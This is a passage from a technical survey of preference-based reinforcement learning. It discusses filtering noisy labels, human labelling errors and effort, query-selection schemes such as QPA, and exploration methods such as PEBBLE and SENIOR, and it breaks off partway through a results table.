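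If the loss is below a lower threshold, the program trains on the label as given. If the loss is above 6.9, which means the model assigned the answer a probability below 1 in 1,000, the program reverses the label and trains on the result. It leaves out labels whose loss falls between the two thresholds, though it may use them later, when the model has changed.

The lower threshold comes from a short proof. Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong answer. A reversed label must therefore have a loss of at least

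$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2, for example, every reversed label has a loss of at least 1.7, so reversed labels are easy to separate from correct ones. In practice, the program calculates $\rho$ from the labels it accepted as correct in the last round. Correct labels can also have a high loss when the behaviour is unfamiliar, so the program adds a margin that shrinks over time.

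The proof assumes that the model already fits the correct labels well. If it does not, the filter can throw out labels that would correct the model. On the button task, the threshold settled at 0.71, so the program treated a label as correct only if the model had given it a probability of at least 49%.

A good starting point for the reward model therefore matters. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores for an intrinsic reward, before any labels arrive. During this phase, RIME trains the reward model to predict that intrinsic reward, so the model is already consistent with the critic when labelling starts. On the walker, with 30% of labels wrong, this warm start alone raised the return from 431 to 483, and the filter alone raised it to 457. Together they raised it to 741.

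RIME succeeded at button-pressing 86% of the time and PEBBLE 50%, averaged over five label error rates from 10% to 30%. The two performed equally well on the running cheetah task. Three methods designed to need fewer labels, SURF, RUNE and MRN, did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of feedback efficiency has made methods too dependent on good labels.

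RIME needs more labels as errors increase, and those averages include larger label budgets at the higher error rates. With the smaller budgets and 30% of labels wrong, RIME was no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped (117 against 125) and worse at hammering (2% success against 16%). At a 45% error rate, it failed on the walker even with 10,000 labels. The filter needs enough correct labels to establish a pattern before it can recognise labels that don't fit.

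*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models from different starting points to reduce the risk that a model keeps reinforcing its own errors. Each model selects the 60% of labels in a batch on which it has the lowest loss, and the next model trains on them. On a hammering task with 40% of labels wrong, about 80% of the selected labels were correct. For every 100 labels, then, about 12 of the 60 selected were wrong, compared with an expected 24 if the 60 had been chosen at random.

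TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The policy first learns to copy them, and they then make up a quarter to a half of its training data. On the button task with 40% of labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely and the three-model filter alone reached about 40% success. Adding one demonstration to the filter raised this to about 90%. PEBBLE with the same demonstration did much worse, so the demonstration alone does not explain the result.

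Its need for demonstrations limits where the method applies, since people often choose preference-based learning because they cannot demonstrate the task. Huang and colleagues also note that the share of labels kept should ideally match the share that is correct, but nobody knows the correct share in advance when the teacher is human.

TREND was also tested with labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, an early vision-language model that newer ones have long since surpassed. On the drawer task, 36% of the labels were wrong, yet TREND still reached about 90% success, compared with about 20% without filtering or demonstrations. On the other two tasks, up to half the labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

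### How people err

Most of these tests used random errors. People can also make consistent errors, which the model can learn. The loss on the mislabelled comparisons is then low, so a filter of this kind would keep them.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an error that arises when a teacher misjudges the agent's ability. Suppose a robot can carry a glass by a short route along a table edge or by a longer, safer one. The short route is better only if the robot is skilful enough to finish it. A teacher who overestimates the robot will prefer clips of the risky route, and one who underestimates it will prefer the safe route even when the robot could manage the short one. In a study with human participants, beliefs about the agent's ability significantly changed people's preferences. *B-Pref* does not include such beliefs in any of its teachers.

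Measured error rates vary widely. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. The students' answers were inconsistent with an expert-written reward almost 40% of the time.

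Some of that 40% may be legitimate disagreement, since the students were told only the goal, and people can reasonably rank two failed backflips differently. RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels, but it failed on the cheetah running task when 40% of labels were wrong at random, even with 10,000 labels. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. One possible explanation is that the students disagreed with the expert reward mainly on close pairs, where a wrong answer does less harm.

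Better instructions can greatly reduce errors. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no experience of reinforcement learning. For a simulated left turn in traffic, they gave the workers five examples with explanations, and discarded work that scored too low on test questions with known answers. The remaining labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time.

### How long people take

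The students in the backflip experiment spent about five minutes labelling, or three seconds per label for 100 labels. The time per label was shorter if the five minutes also covered the 100 labels for PEBBLE, whose clips the researchers mixed in. But the whole job took about 20 minutes, because the students had to wait while the agent trained between sessions. Benchmarks that count only queries don't measure this waiting time. With a budget of 10,000 labels in sessions of 50, which is common for robot-arm tasks, the teacher would have to come back for 200 sessions.

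People also label at an uneven pace. In the 2017 Atari experiments, agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be due to mistakes, disagreement between contractors, or bursts of labelling that concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

There is little evidence on how fatigue affects labelling accuracy. A budget of 10,000 labels would take more than eight hours even at three seconds each, and five minutes of labelling cannot show how accurate a person would be after several hours.

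### Whether scripted results carry over to people

The most direct comparison comes from *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run, with 1,000 labels per task in ten rounds. Fifty people judged each pair of behaviours, and the most common answer became the label. Participants could also call a tie or answer "cannot tell". "Cannot tell" was the most common answer for at most 27 of the 200 pairs in a round.

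The table gives returns as a fraction of those from training on the true reward. The last round of labels came at step 190,000.

| Task | Human labels, up to the last round | Scripted labels, up to the last round | Human labels, afterwards | Scripted labels, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

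In the first round, when both teachers judged the same clips of aimless movement, human labels gave better results on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues think people judge well when the differences between clips are large, but find the comparison harder once most clips are close to the goal. Using only the pairs on which people largely agreed did not help much.

A vote among 50 people removes most random mistakes, so the late gap probably reflects consistent differences between people and the scripted reward. The scoring also favours the scripted teacher, because the same reward produced its labels and measures success. A single user may do worse than this crowd, because there are no other votes to correct their mistakes.

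Human labels do not always train worse agents than scripted labels. Yuan and colleagues tested both in offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. On five Atari games, agents trained on 2,000 human comparisons per game scored higher on average than those trained on scripted ones. The difference was small on most games but large on Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 with human labels and 3.0 with scripted ones.

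Their results also show that the choice of teacher can change which design looks best. Using the offline algorithm TD3BC, they compared a simple reward network that scores each step separately with a transformer, which can weigh the steps of a clip against each other. Across nine locomotion datasets, the simple network averaged 75 to the transformer's 63 with scripted labels, but 52 to 72 with human labels. With two other algorithms, the type of label did not change which network scored higher. Each average covers only three runs, and offline learning avoids the exploration problem.

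There is less evidence for agents that gather their own experience. RIME beat PEBBLE both with the five students and with scripted teachers. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, first teach the reward model that random behaviour deserves a low reward. They tested this method with 16 people and report that it works with human teachers too. Metcalf and colleagues tested only one learning method, so their study cannot show whether methods rank differently with human teachers than with scripted ones. No trial has yet had several leading methods learn the same tasks online, once from scripted teachers and once from ordinary people working alone.

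## Choosing which pairs of behaviour to ask about

A teacher can answer only a tiny share of the possible questions. One hundred episodes of 1,000 steps contain 95,100 50-step clips, which make about 4.5 billion pairs, and the budget may cover only 100 of them. Choosing the pairs well takes no extra time from the teacher, so it looks like an easy way to learn more from each label.

### The value of an answer

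An answer is valuable if it leads the agent to behave better. The formal measure is the expected value of information, which is the improvement in return that the learner can expect from putting query $q$ to the teacher:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}, q, y\big]\Big] - \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of answers so far, $y$ is the teacher's answer to $q$, and $J(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward. The true reward is unknown, so the inner expectations average over the rewards that are still plausible. The first term is the highest expected return achievable after receiving the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the highest expected return achievable without asking.

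Suppose a robot can open a drawer by pulling the handle, which is worth 6, or by hooking a finger behind the edge, which is worth either 8 or 2 with equal probability. Hooking is worth 5 on average, so for now the robot should pull. If a query reveals what hooking is worth, the robot will hook in the good case and pull in the bad one, for an average of 7, so the query is worth 1. Another query might reveal whether kicking the cabinet is worth −5 or −50. Its answer is just as unpredictable, but the robot should not kick in either case, so the query is worth nothing.

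Christiano and colleagues wrote that queries should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, but left this to future work. This value is hard to compute because it involves a maximum over policies. To score one pair, the program would have to update its reward estimate and train a new policy for each possible answer. With two possible answers per pair, choosing one query from a shortlist of 100 pairs would take 200 training runs. The best choice also depends on later queries, since two answers that are useless on their own can be decisive when combined. Lee and colleagues call the search for optimal queries computationally intractable.

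### Cheaper substitutes

Most programs instead score a pair by how much the answer might reveal about the reward, and don't use the policy to calculate the score. In the table, $p_i$ is the probability that the first clip is preferred, according to reward model $i$ in an ensemble of $M$. The average of these probabilities is $\bar p$, and $H$ is the entropy of an answer in bits.

| Scheme | Which pairs it picks |
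|---|---|
| Uniform | Random pairs |
| Disagreement | Those with the largest variance, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$ |
| Entropy | Those with the largest $H(p)$, where $p$ comes from a single reward model |
| Coverage | A set of pairs that represents the whole range of candidates |
| Hybrid | A shortlist by disagreement or entropy, thinned out by coverage |
| Information gain | Those with the largest $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i H(p_i)$ |

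In practice the program does not search all the billions of pairs. It draws a random batch and picks the best pairs from that.

For coverage, Lee and colleagues join the states of both clips into one long list of numbers, $x$, and measure the ordinary distance between such lists. From the random batch $\mathcal{G}$ the program looks for a set of queries $\mathcal{C}$ that makes this quantity small:

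$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{G}}\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\; \lVert x - c \rVert$$

No pair in the batch should be far from the nearest chosen one. The program builds the set greedily, at each step adding the pair farthest from those already chosen.

The uncertainty measures can rank the same pairs quite differently. Suppose an ensemble of three reward models makes these predictions:

| Pair | Predictions | Disagreement | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
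|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly equal clips | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | 5%, 5%, 95% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| A settled question | 95%, 95%, 95% | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

Entropy ranks the nearly equal clips first, although all three models predict about even odds for them. Disagreement and information gain rank the unfamiliar behaviour first, because the models' predictions about it conflict and at least one must be wrong. None of these scores accounts for whether the agent is ever likely to behave that way again.

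### Informative questions against random ones

*B-Pref* compared all of these schemes except information gain, using PEBBLE on the Quadruped task with ten runs each. Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage did no better than random choice and slowed the program down. When the teacher could declare ties, disagreement and entropy led to more of them, so they collected fewer clear choices than the other schemes but still produced higher returns. Lee and colleagues think the uncertain pairs were more informative.

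They also tested three schedules for spreading queries over training. The uniform schedule puts the same number of queries in every feedback session. The decaying schedule makes the number roughly proportional to $T/(t+T)$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the episode length, and the increasing schedule makes it roughly proportional to $(T+t)/T$. With the same total budget, the first session was twice as large under the decaying schedule as under the uniform one, and half as large under the increasing one. In most environments, neither did much better than the uniform schedule, even when the teacher made no mistakes.

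Other results for uncertainty-based selection are less encouraging than the one on Quadruped. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by ensemble disagreement, which they called a crude approximation, and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* went back to choosing clips at random, because selecting by disagreement had brought no improvement and had slowed reward model updates.

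Poor uncertainty estimates could be one reason. The members of an ensemble learn from the same few labels, so on unfamiliar behaviour they may all make the same mistake and show no disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that nobody has fully studied the accuracy of approximations from optimal experimental design when the reward model is a deep network.

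Recent methods try to estimate the uncertainty better without the computation a large ensemble needs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) first trains the reward network on a few labels and records how its weights change. It then keeps a probability distribution over the weights along the few directions in which they moved most, and updates it after every answer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain, and estimates the uncertainty from how sharply the loss rises when those weights change.

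The most uncertain pairs may also be hard to judge. If an arm barely moves in either clip, both the models and the teacher may be unable to tell which is better. *SPEAR* therefore weights each pair's information gain by the probability that its teacher, a vision-language model, can tell the clips apart. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that answers are unreliable both when two options are nearly identical and when they have nothing in common. Their method also computes the best pair instead of searching a pool for it. That suits a task like tuning a robot's controller, where any combination of settings is a valid option, but a clip has to show behaviour the agent can actually produce. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) concentrates on the features of the reward that are still underspecified. It assumes that the person will attend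 mainly to those features in a given query, so it favours pairs that differ in them.

All of these methods could improve what the reward model learns from an answer, but the agent benefits only if this affects what it does next.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has outgrown

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that many queries are about behaviour the agent no longer shows. The stored clips include early attempts that the current policy would rarely repeat. A reward model can be very uncertain about these clips, so they score highly as queries, but the answers have little effect on the policy. The query about kicking the cabinet has the same problem.

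Hu and colleagues first demonstrated this with a point that moves on a flat square. It starts at (1, 1) and should reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible. It can move up to 1 unit along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine diagonal steps. The hidden reward is minus the distance to the goal. The teacher answered only eight queries, one per session, about clips of five steps. The program picked the first query at random and the rest in one of three ways: uniformly, by disagreement, or from the agent's latest movements. They then plotted the chosen clips against the places that the current policy visited. Most of the clips chosen uniformly or by disagreement fell outside those places, and the agent learned considerably better from queries about its latest movements. The learned reward differed from the true one but discouraged detours more strictly.

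Eight labels on a toy task are weak evidence, so they ran a similar check on three locomotion tasks. For each query, they calculated how likely the current policy was to produce the actions in the clips. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's usual queries. When they restricted PEBBLE to recent clips and changed nothing else, both the likelihood and the returns rose substantially.

A short proof supports the idea. Suppose that, on average over the states and actions the current policy visits, the reward model's error is at most $\epsilon$ per step. Suppose also that the critic estimates the return under this learned reward with an average error of at most $\alpha$. The critic's estimate of the true return is then wrong by at most this much on average:

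$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the return. Errors about behaviour that the policy never shows do not affect the bound, so correcting them with more labels does not tighten it.

However, the bound covers only how well the critic evaluates the policy's current behaviour. To improve the policy, the actor must compare its usual actions with ones it rarely takes, and the bound guarantees nothing about those rare actions. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an intuitive explanation and did not try to make it tight.

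Their method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. The program draws its queries at random from the agent's 10 most recent trajectories, each of which is a whole episode. It needs only one reward model, because it does not measure disagreement.
2. Half of the experience that trains the critic comes from the whole replay buffer, and the other half from those recent trajectories. After the last label, the program goes back to sampling the whole buffer evenly.
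3. The program cuts 20 shorter pairs, of 35 to 45 steps, out of each labelled pair and gives them all the same label.

In these experiments, PEBBLE chose its queries from the agent's latest 100 trajectories, not its whole history. On the walker, 100 trajectories take 100,000 steps, which is five times the interval between feedback sessions. QPA's 10 trajectories cover half of one interval. Once PEBBLE's pool is full, a random pair has only about a 1% chance of coming entirely from the latest 10 trajectories.

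The table gives the average and standard deviation over five runs with a scripted teacher, using returns for the locomotion tasks and success rates for the three robot-arm tasks. SURF, the third method, supplements the teacher's labels by treating the reward model's most confident predictions as extra labels.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 |
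| Walker, walk | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 |
| Door unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 51% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 |
| Drawer open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 47% ± 43 | 65% ± 43 |
| Door open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 |

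On the walker, QPA did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. On the robot arm, its lead over PEBBLE averaged 6 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. QPA also beat PEBBLE on the cheetah task with 100 labels from two of the researchers, who could skip pairs that were hard to judge.

Hu and colleagues then added the three changes to PEBBLE one at a time. Recent queries helped on their own, but the full benefit needed the half-and-half replay as well. The replay alone helped slightly on some tasks. Cutting up the labelled clips usually helped. The researchers also varied the number of trajectories in the recent pool. A pool of 50 removed the benefit on the running Quadruped task, presumably because it included too much outdated behaviour. A pool of 5 was not always better than 10, perhaps because the clips in a very small pool resemble each other.

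If outdated clips are the main problem, clever selection should matter less when every candidate is current. QPA picks at random from its recent pool. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a related case with language models, where the candidates are answers that the current model has just written. It compared random pairs with pairs chosen first by uncertainty and then by the gap in reward, on the same budget, and found random selection hard to beat. But *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that active selection of answer pairs produced significantly stronger reward models and language models than fixed selection rules did, so the question is not settled for language models either.

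Offline learning provides another test of Hu and colleagues' explanation. The policy trains only after the teacher has answered all the queries, so there is no current policy whose behaviour the queries could miss. *OPRIDE* (2026) found in its experiments that disagreement was the best way to choose queries for OPRL, an earlier offline method. This fits the explanation, although a result from one method is weak evidence.

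### Whether recent clips are enough

Hu and colleagues go further and conclude that using queries to explore wastes labels. On locomotion tasks, they drew 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent clips. Performance fell in both cases. They argue that searching the whole buffer finds high-reward behaviour only by chance, and that with a small query budget it is better to help the current policy improve step by step. This leaves exploration to the agent, which soft actor-critic already rewards for acting randomly. QPA did worse when they removed that incentive.

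Critics reply that a reward model trained only on current behaviour has blind spots. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward models reliably judged behaviour similar to their labelled examples but failed on new behaviour the agent reached by exploring. These failures matter most close to the current policy, because there they determine how the policy changes next. Their method has the agent explore sparsely sampled behaviour close to what it currently does, then mixes familiar and unfamiliar clips in the queries. They report that it used feedback more efficiently than the methods they compared it with.

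In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) agree that outdated clips waste labels, and they choose clips that the current policy would be likely to produce. But they found that such queries alone can give overly local guidance, so that the reward model overfits to the early labels and the critic overestimates returns. Their method resets both networks when the critic's output suggests this is happening.

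Driss and colleagues avoid very similar pairs by drawing recent clips from several different policies. *UBP2* (2026) ranks pairs from the whole replay buffer by predicted preference plus uncertainty, although Hu and colleagues advise against choosing from the whole buffer.

These results conflict less than they seem to. When Hu and colleagues widened the pool, they mostly added old clips of what the agent used to do, which are largely irrelevant to the next policy update. Zhu and colleagues added new clips of behaviour just outside what the agent does now, which may show exactly what the agent is about to try. The 20% and 50% tests are therefore good evidence against asking about clips from much earlier in training, but much weaker evidence against exploring through queries in general.

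Cercola and colleagues also found that a mixture worked best on a small optimisation problem, in which a program searched for the lowest point of a mathematical function with a narrow, curved valley, using only comparisons between points. Each query compared a promising point with a rival. The program could choose strong rivals, choose rivals for which the outcome was most uncertain, or weight the two criteria together. Over 38 runs, an equal weighting needed the fewest queries. The problem has only two dimensions, and no agent has to reach the points before asking about them, so the result is weak evidence about the right mixture for a robot.

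### A later comparison on the robot arm

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared QPA with PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks. Both averaged 53% success after a million steps, but QPA did much better than PEBBLE on some tasks and much worse on others.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | 250 | 82% | 90% |
| Window close | 250 | 60% | 26% |
| Handle press | 250 | 42% | 80% |
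| Window open | 250 | 20% | 36% |
| Door open | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Door unlock | 1,000 | 52% | 28% |

Much of this could be chance. Each figure is an average of five runs, and on these tasks a run tends either to succeed almost always or to fail almost always. If the runs varied as much as those of Hu and colleagues, with a standard deviation of about 40 points, the standard error would be about 25 points for each difference and about 10 for the average difference over all six tasks. The 6-point advantage that Hu and colleagues measured on the robot arm could easily go undetected in such a test. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 120 runs per method on each task.

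The experiments also differed in design. Hu and colleagues gave the teacher 2,000 queries for unlocking the door and 3,000 for opening it, while Ni and colleagues allowed 1,000 for each. PEBBLE chose its queries by disagreement in the first study and by entropy in the second, so the two studies compared QPA with slightly different versions of PEBBLE.

QPA also offers less benefit on these tasks because its pool is larger. Both studies used the 60 most recent trajectories for opening the door and 30 for the other tasks, instead of the 10 that worked well for most locomotion tasks. A pool of 60 is not very different from the 100 that PEBBLE used in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

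The tasks may be part of the explanation. A walker that falls over is still moving, and its latest attempts usually differ in ways that a teacher can rank. But an arm that has not yet found the window handle may produce dozens of recent clips that are all equally useless. An older clip in which the arm bumped the window by chance could then be the most useful one in the buffer, and QPA would already have dropped it from its pool. This might explain the poor result on closing the window, though nobody has checked which clips the teacher saw. If the arm has never touched the window, the choice of query makes no difference, because the agent first has to find the handle.

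## Reaching the states that matter

If a drawer stays shut in every stored clip, two reward functions that differ only in the value of an open drawer predict the same labels, so no query built from those clips can distinguish them.

A neural network reward model extrapolates from its training clips, so it still predicts a reward for an open drawer even if no clip shows one. Sometimes it extrapolates well. If the teacher keeps preferring clips in which the hand is closer to the handle, the model may also give a high reward for touching the handle, which can lead the agent to touch it for the first time. This works when the true reward rises gradually on the way to the goal. If the reward comes only at the goal, the agent has to reach the goal by accident before the teacher can express a preference for it.

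### How rarely a random walk finds the goal

Suppose an untrained agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and takes 10 steps, each one cell to the left or right with equal probability. The goal is 8 cells to the right. There are 1,024 equally likely walks. Four reach the goal by going right on each of the first eight steps, whatever the last two are. Eight more step left once among the first eight steps and reach the goal on the tenth. The chance of reaching the goal is therefore 12/1,024, or about 1.2%. If each query compares two whole walks, about one pair in 43 includes a walk that reaches the goal.

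That is manageable, since 100 random pairs have about a 90% chance of including the goal at least once. But the odds get worse quickly as the goal gets farther away. If the goal is 16 cells away and the agent has 20 steps, only about one pair in 2,260 includes it.

Now suppose there is also a smaller reward 3 cells to the left. About a third of the random walks reach it, so it dominates the first labels. The teacher correctly prefers those walks, and the agent learns to step left more often. The table shows how this affects the agent's ability to reach the original goal, assuming that it chooses each step independently.

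| Chance of stepping right | Chance of reaching the far goal | Pairs that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 1 in 43 |
| 40% | 0.19% | 1 in 260 |
| 30% | 0.018% | 1 in 2,800 |
| 20% | 0.0006% | 1 in 86,000 |

Each round of training makes the better goal harder to discover, even though all the labels are correct and the agent follows them.

### PEBBLE: exploring before the first question

The obvious remedy is better state coverage: the agent's experience should include more of the possible situations before the teacher starts answering. PEBBLE, the method that most later ones extend, does this in a first phase without any labels. For 10,000 steps, or about ten locomotion episodes, the agent receives an intrinsic reward for going where it has rarely been. Lee and colleagues give the formula in *B-Pref*:

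$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state $s_t$ among the states in the replay buffer. A state far from all earlier ones gets a large bonus, and each doubling of the distance adds about 0.69. The program then divides the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep the scale steady.

The formula comes from a way of estimating entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits over the state space. Entropy is the average negative log density of visits. If the $k$-th nearest of $N$ stored states lies at distance $\rho$, the local density is roughly $k/N$ divided by the volume of a ball of radius $\rho$. In $n$ dimensions that volume grows as $\rho^n$, so the negative log density is $n \log \rho$ plus a constant. An agent that maximises the log distance therefore tends to maximise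 the entropy of its visits.

An untrained agent mostly twitches, so a teacher can hardly rank one clip above another. After this first phase, the clips show more varied and coherent movement. The experience from this phase also remains useful for training the policy, because the program relabels it with rewards once a reward model exists. The usual loop then begins, using three reward networks and choosing queries by entropy.

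Lee and colleagues found that adding pre-training to relabelling sped up learning and raised the final return on the four-legged walking task. Pre-training also helped their on-policy comparison method, PrefPPO, on two of the three locomotion tasks. But PrefPPO still never matched an agent trained with the same algorithm on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels.

PEBBLE drops the bonus when labelling starts, and after that it relies on the randomness in soft actor-critic's policy to find new states.

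### Why opening a drawer takes so many queries

PEBBLE's query budgets varied enormously from one kind of behaviour to another.

| Behaviour | Teacher | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Walking or running | Scripted | 400, 700 or 1,400 |
| Closing a drawer, opening a window or door, pressing a button | Scripted | 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 |
| Opening a drawer, sweeping an object into a hole | Scripted | 25,000 or 50,000 |
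| Swinging a pole on a cart | The researchers | 50 |
| A backflip by a one-legged robot | The researchers | 50 |
| Waving one front leg of a four-legged robot | The researchers | 200 |
| Walking naturally on two legs | The researchers | 200 |

The contrast between 50 and 50,000 queries is partly due to how the experiments were set up. The researchers had no success rate to reach for the behaviours they taught, which they judged by eye. The robot-arm clips were also shorter, at 10 steps instead of 50, so 50,000 queries showed the teacher only about seven times as much behaviour as 1,400 locomotion queries. The arm also had to handle starting and goal positions that changed at random.

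Exploration probably accounts for some of the rest. Every behavior the researchers taught was a movement of the robot's own body or of a pole attached to it. A leg moves in almost every clip, so the teacher can reward a slightly better wave from the first session. By contrast, a robot arm has to find a separate object before it can manipulate that object.

The best comparison is between closing and opening the same drawer. An arm moving at random can push a drawer shut, but it is unlikely to catch the handle and pull. *SPEAR* tests PEBBLE on both tasks with a scripted teacher and the same schedule of 40 queries every 10,000 steps. By the end of training, PEBBLE succeeded 88% of the time at closing the drawer and 10% at opening it. Opening also requires more precise movement, so it might remain harder even for an agent that had already found the handle.

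### Most new states are irrelevant

An agent that seeks novelty does very well in the corridor. It soon walks straight towards one end or the other, because those are the only two directions, and it quickly covers the 17 cells from 8 on the left to 8 on the right. The same range contains 4,913 cells in three dimensions and about 24 million in six. Ten thousand steps of pre-training could visit at most 0.04% of the six-dimensional cells.

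A robot arm's state has many dimensions, and very few of its possible states involve the drawer. If the workspace is a one-metre cube and the hand must enter a 5-centimetre cube around the handle, the target fills only 1/8,000 of the workspace. The agent can collect novelty bonuses for a long time just by moving the arm through empty space in new ways.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *ContactExplorer*, describe this problem for robot hands and propose counting contacts instead of states. Their program divides the object's surface into regions and counts how often each finger has touched each region. A touch earns a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of earlier touches of that kind. A second bonus draws the fingers towards rarely touched regions, since the first gives no guidance until a finger touches the object. The program keeps separate counts for different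 positions of the object, so it treats a familiar grip as new when the object has moved.

On seven tasks, this method learned faster and succeeded more often than other exploration bonuses. It was the only method that made any progress at retrieving an object from a walled space. The agents also had a task reward and no preference labels, so the experiments don't measure feedback efficiency, but they do show that performance depends heavily on how novelty is defined. Defining it by contact works well for manipulation but would not help an agent learn to walk.

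Broad exploration can also make individual queries less useful. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) study agents that should learn several kinds of behaviour, such as running and jumping. They prove that the chance that a comparison is informative about a relevant kind falls at least in proportion to the number of kinds. The chance doesn't fall if the person instead names the behaviour in a single clip or marks it as irrelevant. Their method therefore explores first, asks for names, then rewards the agent for behaviour that a classifier recognises as relevant.

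### SENIOR: steering by past preferences

SENIOR, by Ni and colleagues, keeps the exploration bonus after labelling starts and uses the labelled clips to direct exploration. It also introduces a new way of choosing queries.

The program first draws random pairs of clips from the replay buffer and scores each pair for movement. For each clip, it estimates the density of the hand's positions by placing a small bell curve on each position and averaging the curves. If the hand stays in one place, the curves overlap and the density is high. A pair's motion score is the inverse of the total density along both clips, and the program keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores.

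Next, the program finds the main axis of movement in each clip, along which the hand's positions vary most, and represents it by a vector of length 1. It selects the pairs with the lowest product $\mathbf{v}^0 \cdot \mathbf{v}^1$ to show the teacher two clear movements in different directions. As written, however, the formula cannot distinguish pulling from pushing. An axis has no forward or backward, so the sign of its vector is arbitrary, and the product for two parallel movements can be 1 or −1.

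The exploration bonus uses the same kind of density estimate. For a hand position $\mathbf{p}$, the program computes

$$g(\mathbf{p}) = \frac{\hat f_{\mathcal P}(\mathbf{p})}{\hat f_{\mathcal E}(\mathbf{p})}$$

The numerator is the density of positions in a sample of the preference data, and the denominator is the density of positions in a sample of all the agent's experience. The program rescales the ratio to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight that starts at 0.1 and shrinks over time, and adds the result to the learned reward. Here is how it might work for a door lock, with invented densities.

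| Position of the hand | Density in preference data | Density in experience | Ratio | Bonus before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the lock | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 1 |
| At the starting point | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| In a corner that no labelled clip shows | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

SENIOR favours the lock, whereas a pure novelty bonus would favour the corner. Ni and colleagues describe the numerator as measuring what people prefer, but they don't specify whether it leaves out the clips that the teacher rejected. If it includes them, the ratio partly measures what the teacher has been shown rather than what the teacher prefers.

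The SENIOR paper adds its method to two existing ones, PEBBLE and MRN, and tests both versions on the same six robot-arm tasks as QPA, with 250 or 1,000 labels per task from a scripted teacher. The table gives the average success rate over all six tasks. RUNE, one of the methods in the comparison, rewards the agent for visiting states where the reward models' predictions differ.

| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
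|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| QPA | 45% | 53% |
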